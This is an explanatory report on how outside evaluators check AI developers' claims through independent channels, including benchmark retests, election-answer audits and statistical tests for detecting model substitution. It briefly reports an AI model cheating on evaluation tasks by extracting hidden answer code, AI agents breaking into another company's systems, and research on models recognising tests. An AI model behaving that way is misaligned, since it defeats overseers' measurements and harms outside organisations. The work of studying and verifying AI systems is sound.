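# How outside evaluators can check AI developers' claims without the developer's permission

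## What is an information channel that the developer does not control?

AI developers, the companies that build AI models, make most of the public claims about how capable their models are, how they behave, and what the company did before releasing them. Customers and regulators can seldom check these claims themselves, so much of the checking falls to outside evaluators, people or organizations that assess a developer's systems or statements but are not part of the developer. These evaluators learn about the inside of a company mostly through developer-granted access, which is access to models, staff or documents that the developer chooses to give and can end.

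An independent channel is a source of evidence about a developer's claim that the developer does not fully control. Examples include a customer's saved conversation with a chatbot, a company's server log after somebody else's AI agent has broken in, and a planning application for a data centre. Developers have some control over almost every source, so a channel can count as independent even if the developer partly controls it.

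### The ordinary arrangement

The evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, 2026) is a useful example because METR published the terms along with the results. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the finished model and a version without its guardrails, both through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to a model and receive its answers). It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model writes on its way to an answer), a setup guide and written answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text before METR could publish it.

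In practice, OpenAI's review seems to have been mild. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would look for confidential material and leave the conclusions alone, and METR changed no conclusion as a result of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. This kind of contractual power to remove material before publication is called a redaction right. METR had accepted the same confidentiality and approval terms for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. After OpenAI reviewed the even earlier GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato listed what METR had cut: some wording about an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report.

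OpenAI could veto only what relied on its private information, so METR remained free to publish anything based solely on public information. This is the main practical reason for an evaluator to want evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

METR also has better access than most evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They rarely if ever saw training data, a model's internals or even basic documents about how the company had trained and deployed it. They worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. They also needed the developer's goodwill to see the next model, which gave them a reason to soften their findings. Evaluators also have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week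 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes and defends much the same arrangement in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to yield useful results and give them "only the minimum information necessary". Developers' published safety policies give them similar discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Developers have good reason for some of this caution. An evaluator who sees the probabilities a model assigns to each word can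 work out details of its architecture, and a leak of known weaknesses in a safety filter would help attackers. METR itself considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets.

Still, the developer being examined sets most of the terms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier work by Raji and colleagues on audits that were called "external" even though the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and could sometimes veto bad results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers also largely control how the results are interpreted. New laws change this only partly. Illinois will require large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, but the developer still hires the auditor. California's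 scheme for designating verification organisations does not require developers to use one. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised some evaluators deeper, employee-like access inside the company, but the companies still decide whether to grant it.

### How much confidence granted access can buy

Brundage and colleagues think outside auditors have too little access and should get more. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checking of developers' safety and security claims and practices, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade these audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

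| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still has to assume | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of one system, plus a little inside information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, internal documents, staff interviews | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | $1 million or more |
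| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | No wholly unknown method of evasion exists | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the Brundage group counted a few recent assessments as AAL-1, expected AAL-2 to become feasible during the year, and judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. The levels achievable now or soon can therefore catch errors and carelessness, but they are weak against a company that is trying to mislead evaluators. Evidence that the company did not help select is most valuable in that case.

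The best argument against relying on such evidence, made in the same paper, is that outside information is often misleading and will become less informative as developers run their riskiest systems only internally and publish less about dangerous capabilities. This argument seems right for some claims and much less so for others.

### Five kinds of claim

To verify, in the vocabulary of *Frontier AI Auditing*, is to confirm whether a specific claim is true; to evaluate is to measure or characterise a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification needs a claim definite enough to be false, and developers' safety claims are often too vague for that. The definite ones fall into roughly five kinds:

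- Capability, or what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get it to. Example: the model cannot give meaningful help with building a biological weapon.
- Everyday behaviour, or what the product does for ordinary users. Example: the assistant does not invent court cases when a user asks for precedents.
- Safeguards. Example: the filter refuses requests for working malware, including reworded ones.
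- Incidents. Example: none of the company's AI agents entered another organisation's systems last year.
- Internal process. Example: the safety team signed off on the model before launch.

Customers can test claims about everyday behaviour and safeguards because these claims concern the product they use. They do this through black-box testing, which means sending inputs and observing outputs without seeing the model's internals. (Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals, and white-box access gives a full one.) Claims about capability are harder to test this way because guardrails on the commercial product can hide what the underlying model can do, as Charnock and colleagues note, and limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics. An outsider can refute a claim that the model cannot do something by getting the model to do it, but a failed attempt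 is only weak evidence that the claim is true.

Capability is hard to measure even when the developer grants access. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR did not endorse either figure.

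Outsiders can check a developer's claim about an incident if someone other than the developer saw it, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its production systems. Internal processes leave the least evidence outside the company, so checking claims about them usually requires a document or a person from inside.

### Who creates the evidence, who holds it, who can cut it off

A developer's control over a source depends on who creates the evidence, who holds it, and who can cut off access to it. A developer that writes the record chooses what goes into it, and one that has the only copy can withhold or edit it. If the developer can cut off access, the evaluator may get only one look, and knows this while writing up the findings.

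| Channel | Who creates the evidence | Who holds it | Who can cut it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer-granted access (for comparison) | The evaluator, using systems and documents the developer selects | The evaluator, under a confidentiality agreement | The developer, at any time the contract allows |
| Public product or API | The evaluator writes the inputs; the developer's system produces the outputs | The evaluator, who saves the logs | The developer, by closing the account or by changing or retiring the model |
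| Users' own records | Users and the developer's system together | Users, for what they have saved; the developer, for the rest | Each user; the developer, for history nobody has exported |
| Public outputs (text, code or images that users publish) | Users, with the developer's system | Websites and archives | The hosting site or the person who posted |
| Incident databases | Victims, journalists and volunteer editors | The database's operator | The operator or its funders |
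| Organisations harmed by an AI system | The organisation's own logging and investigators | The organisation | The organisation; the developer, if a settlement buys silence |
| Leaked documents and insiders | The developer's staff | The insider, then a journalist or evaluator | The insider; the developer, by restricting who sees what or by going to court |
| Procurement files | The public buyer, and the developer as bidder | The public buyer | The buyer, by refusing or blacking out; the developer can plead trade secrets |
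| Court papers | The parties, under the court's rules | The court and the parties | The judge, by sealing; the parties, by settling |
| Physical traces (buildings, power supply, permits) | Builders, utilities, permit offices, satellite operators | The same bodies | Those bodies; the developer can conceal but seldom erase |

Most rows involve the developer in some way, but the consequences differ. A leaked memo came from the developer's own staff, so it may bear directly on internal process, but the person who leaked it chose what to release and may have left out other documents, such as a reply. The memo's value then depends on its provenance, the documented history of who made it, who held it and whether anyone altered it. The developer did not write a harmed organisation's logs, but those logs cover only the part of the event that affected that organisation.

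### A public API is only partly independent

A public API scores in the middle on the test above. Anyone with a payment card can use it, and the developer does not pick the questions, but the customer sends requests to an endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) and has to trust that the same model keeps answering there. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators run into providers that swap in a weaker or compressed model at busy times without notice, updates during a test that invalidate earlier results, very low request limits, and faults that appear only after hours of running. These problems don't require bad faith, since a provider managing its load can spoil an evaluation without knowing that one is under way.

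Closing an evaluator's account mostly affects future testing, because the evaluator keeps any transcripts already saved. Good logs from last March may be enough to check a claim about how a model behaved then, but the evaluator needs working access to check a claim about how it behaves now.

Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are a stronger example, since anyone can keep a copy that never changes. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations up to September 2026, twelve of them labelled "Partnership". The three with no company involvement all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish weights. The availability of weights may not fully explain this, because Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release, so METR may have had no partnership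 available.

### Producing facts and weighing them

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, divides evaluators' work into fact generation and evidence analysis. Evaluators generate facts when they run a dangerous-capability test or try to break into a company's network. They analyse evidence when they judge whether the evidence in a developer's risk report supports its conclusion, or when they grade companies on what they have published. Shlegeris finds it odd that *Frontier AI Auditing* and similar papers merge the two, since they require different skills. He expects outsiders to generate only a small share of the facts that matter in the period of greatest risk, and companies to report the rest.

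If that forecast is right, most outside analysis will rely on facts the developer supplied. Independent channels will not replace the developer as a source, but evaluators can use them to check a sample of those facts. If a few turn out to be false, evaluators will have less reason to trust the rest.

Shlegeris also asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts the report leaves out. Readers have to trust an auditor who says things look fine based on private evidence, but they can follow the argument themselves if the auditor uses only public evidence. Relying only on public evidence is a problem when a company stays silent. AI Lab Watch, a project that scored developers on public information, marked Google down on security for disclosing little, and some Google DeepMind staff said this made the scores less credible to them. Scoring on a best guess instead would have given companies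 with bad news a reason to keep quiet. Evidence from a third party gives the scorer another basis for judging a company that discloses little.

### Taking part is not the same as being in charge

An evaluator can do skilled, credited work in a test and still have no say over whether the test is repeated. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) begins with Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which joined an international exercise on AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and are co-authors of the exercise's report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model itself.

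Their framework for such cases has four parts: Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power consists of design authority (who decides what to test and how to score it) and infrastructure authority (who controls the computing, data, funding and model access). Access is the terms on which an evaluator may use those resources. Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and fits the place it is supposed to describe. Independence is whether the evaluators can choose their targets, publish, repeat the work and carry on without anyone's approval.

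Adan and colleagues applied this to twelve African evaluation projects and to the ten institutes in three joint testing exercises. The African projects that had design authority but not infrastructure authority never reached more than partial independence. The two that reached a high level, Sunbird AI's speech-recognition work in Uganda and the South African language project SAfriSenti, had both. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues concede that the link is partly true by definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. National wealth alone does not explain which institutes ran models in the joint exercises. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented model runs in any of the three, though it may have chosen that role.

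Under the framework, evaluators have infrastructure authority if they control their resources for the funded period and no provider can withdraw those resources at will. This is close to asking who can cut off the evidence. A philanthropic grant meets this standard, but free credits from a provider meet it only in part. The African research community Masakhane designed its own benchmark, Uhura, but ran it on OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial APIs, partly with free credits from OpenAI. Paying with grant money would have removed the dependence on the credits, but the companies would still have controlled the models.

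## What can an evaluator check by using the product as an ordinary customer?

A customer who pays for a model can question it, save the answers and publish them without the developer's approval, although the terms of service may restrict some kinds of testing. That is enough to check many claims about a product on sale. Outsiders already do some of this work better than developers do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 of developers' release reports with 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. The third parties covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance across groups more broadly and rigorously, while developers' own reporting on bias was limited and declining.

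The main difficulty is that the version on sale may not be the version the developer made its claim about. Two such cases became public in April 2025, one at OpenAI and one at Meta.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024. OpenAI's marketing featured the model's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) of very hard mathematics problems. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems for the research institute Epoch AI. The model solved 25.2% of them, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

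OpenAI put o3 on sale the following April. Epoch tested that version and published a score of about 10% on 18 April. o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3, scored 15% to 19% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). AI models have since scored far higher than all of these results, but the possible reasons for the gap still matter because an evaluator who retests a developer's claim today will run into the same ones.

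OpenAI may have used more computing power on each question. A reasoning model usually does better when it can reason for longer, or when it answers many times and a program picks the most common answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer questions rather than to learn. OpenAI promoted the higher score, but Business Ghana points out that the company's December results also included a lower-bound score, which roughly matched Epoch's later result of 10%.

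Epoch also suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, the software around a model that prompts it, runs the code it writes and feeds back the results. This is plausible but hard to check from outside, since customers can use the model but not the scaffold OpenAI's researchers use.

The problems may have differed too. Epoch thought OpenAI might have used an earlier version of FrontierMath with 180 problems, whereas its own test used a later version with 290. If the added problems were harder, o3's score would have fallen even if nothing else had changed. This probably explains some of the drop, but is unlikely to explain all of it. If the later set contained all of the earlier one, a model that solved the same quarter of the original 180 problems, which is 45, and none of the new ones would still score 15.5%. Epoch's 10% corresponds to about 29 problems, and chance would typically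 move a score like that by three or four percentage points at most.

The best-documented explanation is that OpenAI released a different model. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs a separate benchmark called ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems found hard. It tested the December model (now called o3-preview) at OpenAI's invitation, and the public o3 in April. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two models were different, that customers could not get the amount of test-time compute used for the preview's scores, and that it had adjusted the public version for chat and product use (*Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI*, 2025). OpenAI also described the released model as "tuned for speed" (Gülen, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, 2025).

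| Benchmark | December 2024 model | Model on sale in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | Over 25% (OpenAI's own test) | About 10% (Epoch AI's test) |
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 76% with low compute, 88% with high compute (ARC Prize's test) | 41% at low reasoning effort, 53% at medium (ARC Prize's test) |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores are useful because the same outside body tested both models, but they don't isolate a single cause for the difference between them. The model and the compute changed together, and OpenAI said it had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not trained the public model directly on the benchmark.

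An evaluator who tests a product as a customer may not get an answer to every task, and leaving out the missing answers can inflate the score. When ARC Prize tested the public o3 at its "high" reasoning setting, the model answered only 37 of 100 tasks before failing or timing out. It got 82% of those 37 right, close to the December result. That figure overstates its performance, because the answers that came back soonest were more often correct, and weaker settings also tended to fail on the tasks that "high" left unanswered. If the missing tasks count as failures, the score falls to about 30%. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard.

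### What the o3 retest proved

Epoch's retest showed that the o3 customers could buy in April 2025 solved about a tenth of the problems when run the way Epoch ran it. Anyone who had taken the December headline as a description of the coming product now had good reason to stop believing that.

Epoch's retest did not show that OpenAI had made up the 25%. Chen had stated the condition about compute, and a test of the public model can't refute a claim about a different model run with settings that were never on sale. Epoch also couldn't tell how much of the gap came from each cause, because that would have required the December model, OpenAI's scaffold and the original compute budget, which only OpenAI could provide. A customer's retest is therefore much better for checking what the product does than for checking whether the developer was honest about its original experiment.

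Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to The Decoder. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said at the time that he believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the 50 held-back problems.

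This tie doesn't explain why Epoch's result came out lower. If OpenAI had benefited from seeing the problems, o3 would have scored too high, and an evaluator trying to please its funder would be unlikely to have published 10%. The tie's more important effect is on who can repeat the test. Epoch kept the right to test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to give the questions and answers to anyone else. An outsider who doubts the 10% therefore can't repeat the whole test unless OpenAI, whose own claim is in dispute, agrees.

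### Meta's Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick with downloadable weights in April 2025. Its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, gave the model a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, a rating system from chess. Meta said the score came from "an experimental chat version".

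Developers who downloaded Maverick did not get that version. Meta told the news site The Verge that it had used a chat-optimised variant and that it experimented with many versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Meta's fault was not telling readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena similarly said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to win human votes, and LMArena then changed its rules.

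LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it to appeal to voters. LMArena then added the downloadable Maverick to the leaderboard. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user's post reporting that it ranked 32nd.

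This result is easier to interpret than the o3 retest. LMArena could run the released model on the same website, with the same kind of voters and the same scoring, so the difference between the two versions is the obvious explanation for the drop. LMArena had also kept the experimental model's answers, which let outsiders examine a model they couldn't obtain. Epoch had no such record of o3's December run.

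As a precaution, an evaluator can record the exact model name, settings, date and scaffold, and ask the developer for the same details about its own test. Even then, the name may be misleading, but statistical tests can help show whether the same model is still answering.

### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

A large test of chatbots' everyday behaviour before the US midterm elections of November 2026 shows that customers can find out a lot, but can easily end up arguing about which product they tested.

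The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and its founder, Page Gardner (2026), give interim results from 151,872 answers in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to do the work. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search about candidates and voting rules in 63 close races. It took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions to stay close to what voters really ask.

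In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The rate varied by product, with Claude giving wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. The chatbots failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

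NPR reported the test and the companies' responses in November 2026, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test had used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results through the web interface.

If the web results were comparable, Anthropic's explanation can't account for much of Claude's error rate. But Anthropic's objection was reasonable, because the API and the consumer app differ even when they use the same model. Software that calls an API usually supplies its own instructions and decides whether the model can search the web. A consumer app adds the developer's instructions to every conversation, and it may also add search, filters or a notice that sends people to an official voting site. An answer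 from the API, whether right or wrong, therefore doesn't prove what a user of the app would have seen. API results still matter, because other companies build products on the API and their customers may not get the app's safeguards.

In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. They warned in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots. For a 2026 election study, the research organisation ISD chose the default consumer models of six developers and collected 400 responses from each.

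An evaluator can avoid the dispute by sending the same questions through the API and the app on the same day and publishing both sets of answers. Testing the app takes more work, because a program can send thousands of API requests in the time a person needs for a few dozen web conversations. But the app sample can be much smaller than the API sample and still show whether the two error rates are far apart. If the true error rates were 10% and 33%, 200 questions through each route would very likely show the difference.

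The date of the test also matters, because Claude was changing during it. According to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic announced in mid-October that it would add voting information from Democracy Works, including details for each state. An error rate from an October sample may therefore not reflect what Claude told voters in the last days before the election. Brundage and colleagues say that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds.

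The testers also chose the questions, so "one in three" is the error rate on their list, not the share of real voters whom Claude misinformed. That share depends on what people ask, which the developer can see but a customer can't. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) drew on 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer app, were specifically about elections or voting. By Election Day the share had passed 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). These figures measure how often the subject came up, and Anthropic published no error rate alongside them. The nonprofit could measure errors without knowing what voters asked.

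### What customers cannot test

Developers often make claims about models that nobody outside can use yet. In the announcement that promoted Maverick's LMArena score, Meta also said a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks. Behemoth was still in training, so nobody else could check the claim. If Meta had later released a changed version, outsiders would have faced the same problem Epoch had with o3.

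A customer also can't look inside a closed model. Two models may give the same safe answer, one because it was trained to avoid the harmful request and the other because of a filter, and it can be impossible to tell which from the answer alone. The difference matters if somebody steals the model or finds a way around the filter. Customers also usually see only the final answer or a summary of the model's reasoning, rather than the raw chain of thought that OpenAI gave METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, so they may miss signs that a model was guessing, cheating or treating the exercise as a test.

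If a model can recognise a test, it may behave better during the test than it does in ordinary use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. The researchers asked the models directly, so the result does not show that models notice tests unprompted or change their behaviour when they do. Evaluators still have a reason to use questions from real people, as the election testers did, rather than obviously artificial ones.

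The largest gap in what a customer can check is what happens inside the company. A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers can, perhaps with fewer restrictions. Customers can't see that use, or find out whether the company withheld an unfavourable test result before launch. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if it is never released to the public. Reuel and colleagues add that only developers can report with authority where their training data came from, what their systems cost to build and run, and who moderated content. In interviews, developers said they gave such disclosures low priority unless they helped sell the product or were legally required.

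## How can an outsider tell which model is answering?

A test result may no longer apply after the provider updates the model behind a product, makes it cheaper to run, or replaces it. OpenAI confirmed after the o3 retest that the model had changed, but a provider may not disclose such a change. It could also recognise an evaluator's account and give it a better version than other users get.

Customers can compare the model's answers with answers from a model whose identity they trust, and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. Asking the model what it is is unreliable, because whoever runs it can instruct it to give any name.

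### The two-sample test

An auditor can use a two-sample test to check whether two endpoints run the same model. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to a reference endpoint and to the endpoint in doubt. Models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor collects many answers from each endpoint and compares the two distributions instead of looking for exact matches. The auditor then calculates how large a difference would usually arise if both endpoints ran the same model, and rejects that assumption if the observed difference is larger.

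Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 risky requests to each endpoint, and 2% of the reference's answers are harmful compared with 5% of the suspect's. If both endpoints had the combined rate of 3.5%, the typical chance difference between them would be √(2 × 0.035 × 0.965 / 1,000), or about 0.82 percentage points. The observed gap of 3 points is about 3.65 times as large. Statisticians call this ratio z. A common rule is to reject the assumption that the rates are equal when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about one time in twenty when they are equal. A z at least as far from zero as 3.65 would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tries.

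With 100 requests to each endpoint, the same percentages give a z of about 1.15, and chance produces a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The auditor needs about 590 requests per endpoint for a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size. An auditor who finds no difference may therefore have sent too few requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers' "shadow APIs", also warns that passing such a test doesn't certify faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

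### Comparing whole answers

Counting harmful answers ignores most of the information in a text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares the full answers from two endpoints to judge whether the same model wrote them. The auditor scores the similarity of each pair of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where both have the same character. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity within one endpoint's answers, plus the average within the other's, minus twice the average between the two. If the same model wrote both sets, answers should be about as similar across endpoints as within them, so the statistic should be close to zero. To see how far chance can move it from zero, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups, recalculate the statistic, and repeat many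 times.

In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of altered model. These included quantised models, which store their weights less precisely to save money, and watermarked models, which add a hidden statistical pattern to their text.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints at nine companies, all serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could run the reference models themselves. They found that 11 of the 31 endpoints gave different distributions of answers from the reference models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the nine companies disclosed optimisations that would change the answers. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different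 model, did.

A different distribution isn't necessarily worse. On a coding benchmark, the size of the statistic was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and says that none of the companies knew about the work before publication.

### Why honest providers can fail

A provider can change how a model answers without changing the model. It can alter the temperature (how randomly the model picks words), penalise repetition, add a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer may not see) or switch step-by-step reasoning on and off.

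Suppose a new system prompt raises the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 3%. With 1,000 requests to each endpoint, z is about 1.4 and the provider passes. With 10,000 requests, z is about 4.5 and the provider fails. Collecting more data makes this false alarm more likely because there is a real difference in the answers, which the auditor wrongly attributes to a different model.

The difficulty comes from how the auditor defines honesty. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test tries to reject, is that the provider is honest. If honesty means matching one reference configuration, every other legitimate configuration counts as cheating. A composite null hypothesis instead treats the provider as honest if any configuration on a list of legitimate ones could explain the answers. Gao and colleagues used a short list, accepting an endpoint if it matched Meta's weights at either of two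 common levels of numerical precision.

*CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly a single reference configuration can mislead an auditor of coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code. When an honest service switched off the reasoning mode of the model Qwen3.5-27B, Model Equality Testing and two other published tests rejected the service in every audit. The researchers' own measurements also raised false alarms when they compared services only with the default configuration, and the average false-alarm rate rose from 23.7% to 37.0% as they increased the audit from one batch of tasks to four. When they compared the same measurements with every legitimate configuration, the rate never exceeded 3.9%.

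Requiring a larger difference before reporting a substitution doesn't solve this. Some honest changes of settings altered the agent's behaviour more than replacing the model with a cheap derivative did. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just wide enough to pass all the honest services, they detected substitutes in only 26.3% of the audits that involved one, on average.

### KBF: questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

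In *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting), Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for evidence of a model's identity that ordinary changes of settings hardly affect. They use moderately obscure questions, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes the same wrong one, while other models answer differently. Famous facts are less useful because most models know them, and very obscure ones are less useful because a model tends to guess differently each time.

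The auditor has the reference model propose questions about obscure numerical facts, then stores the questions it answers consistently under varied prompts and settings, along with its answers. The auditor asks the model those questions again to measure how often it contradicts itself, and takes a cautious upper estimate of that rate. The auditor then asks the suspect endpoint the same questions, and flags it if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than the reference model's own inconsistency could explain. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fang and colleagues kept 681 questions, and the model contradicted its stored answers on 4.3% of them.

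They tested the method on 16 commercial endpoints, with each model standing in for others in the same price tier or a more expensive one. It detected all 155 substitutions and rejected none of the 16 controls, in which the claimed model was answering. With only 16 controls, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 17%. Another 28 controls in September 2026 also produced no false alarms, and the combined results lower that upper limit to about 7% for controls of this kind.

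KBF also raised no false alarms in 30 trials in which Fang and colleagues added role instructions, retrieved documents and modest changes of temperature, whereas Model Equality Testing raised 29. But these trials didn't cover every legitimate setting. Lu and colleagues found that KBF wrongly flagged an honest service in 67.5% of audits when the service used Qwen3.5-27B's "thinking" preset.

Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms and flagged seven, six of which claimed to serve a Claude model. On one platform, "Claude Opus 4.6" disagreed with the stored answers 47.9% of the time, which is hard to attribute to small differences in settings. Two other Opus endpoints, at 8.2% and 9.0%, were close to the threshold, so the evidence against them is weaker. In a related comparison across seven platforms that sold Opus at two price levels, the method flagged the cheaper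 version on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. One would expect this pattern if resellers were substituting models to save money, but the test can't show why the answers differ. Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would require further independent evidence.

A reseller could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, KBF detected this 95% of the time once a budget substitute handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the models. A substitute of the same class as the claimed model had to handle 22% to 55% to be detected as often.

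### Three other approaches

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an even simpler test, called distributional fingerprint auditing. The auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models favour different options when they choose "at random", so the frequencies of their choices form a fingerprint. The auditor asks five such questions, 50 times each, and uses a standard chi-squared test to compare the frequencies on each question with 1,000 stored reference answers. The five results are then combined so that one very unusual result counts heavily.

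Miao and colleagues tested 240 pairs of claimed and actual models and found a clear separation between honest service and substitution. For four models studied more closely, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The method is cheap partly because it doesn't allow for changes in settings. For example, a request for answers in another style can change which option a model picks. When the researchers made large configuration changes to GPT-6 Sol, all the audits rejected it, although the underlying model was the same. A flag therefore means that something about the service differs, and the auditor has to rule out a change in settings before alleging that the provider changed the model.

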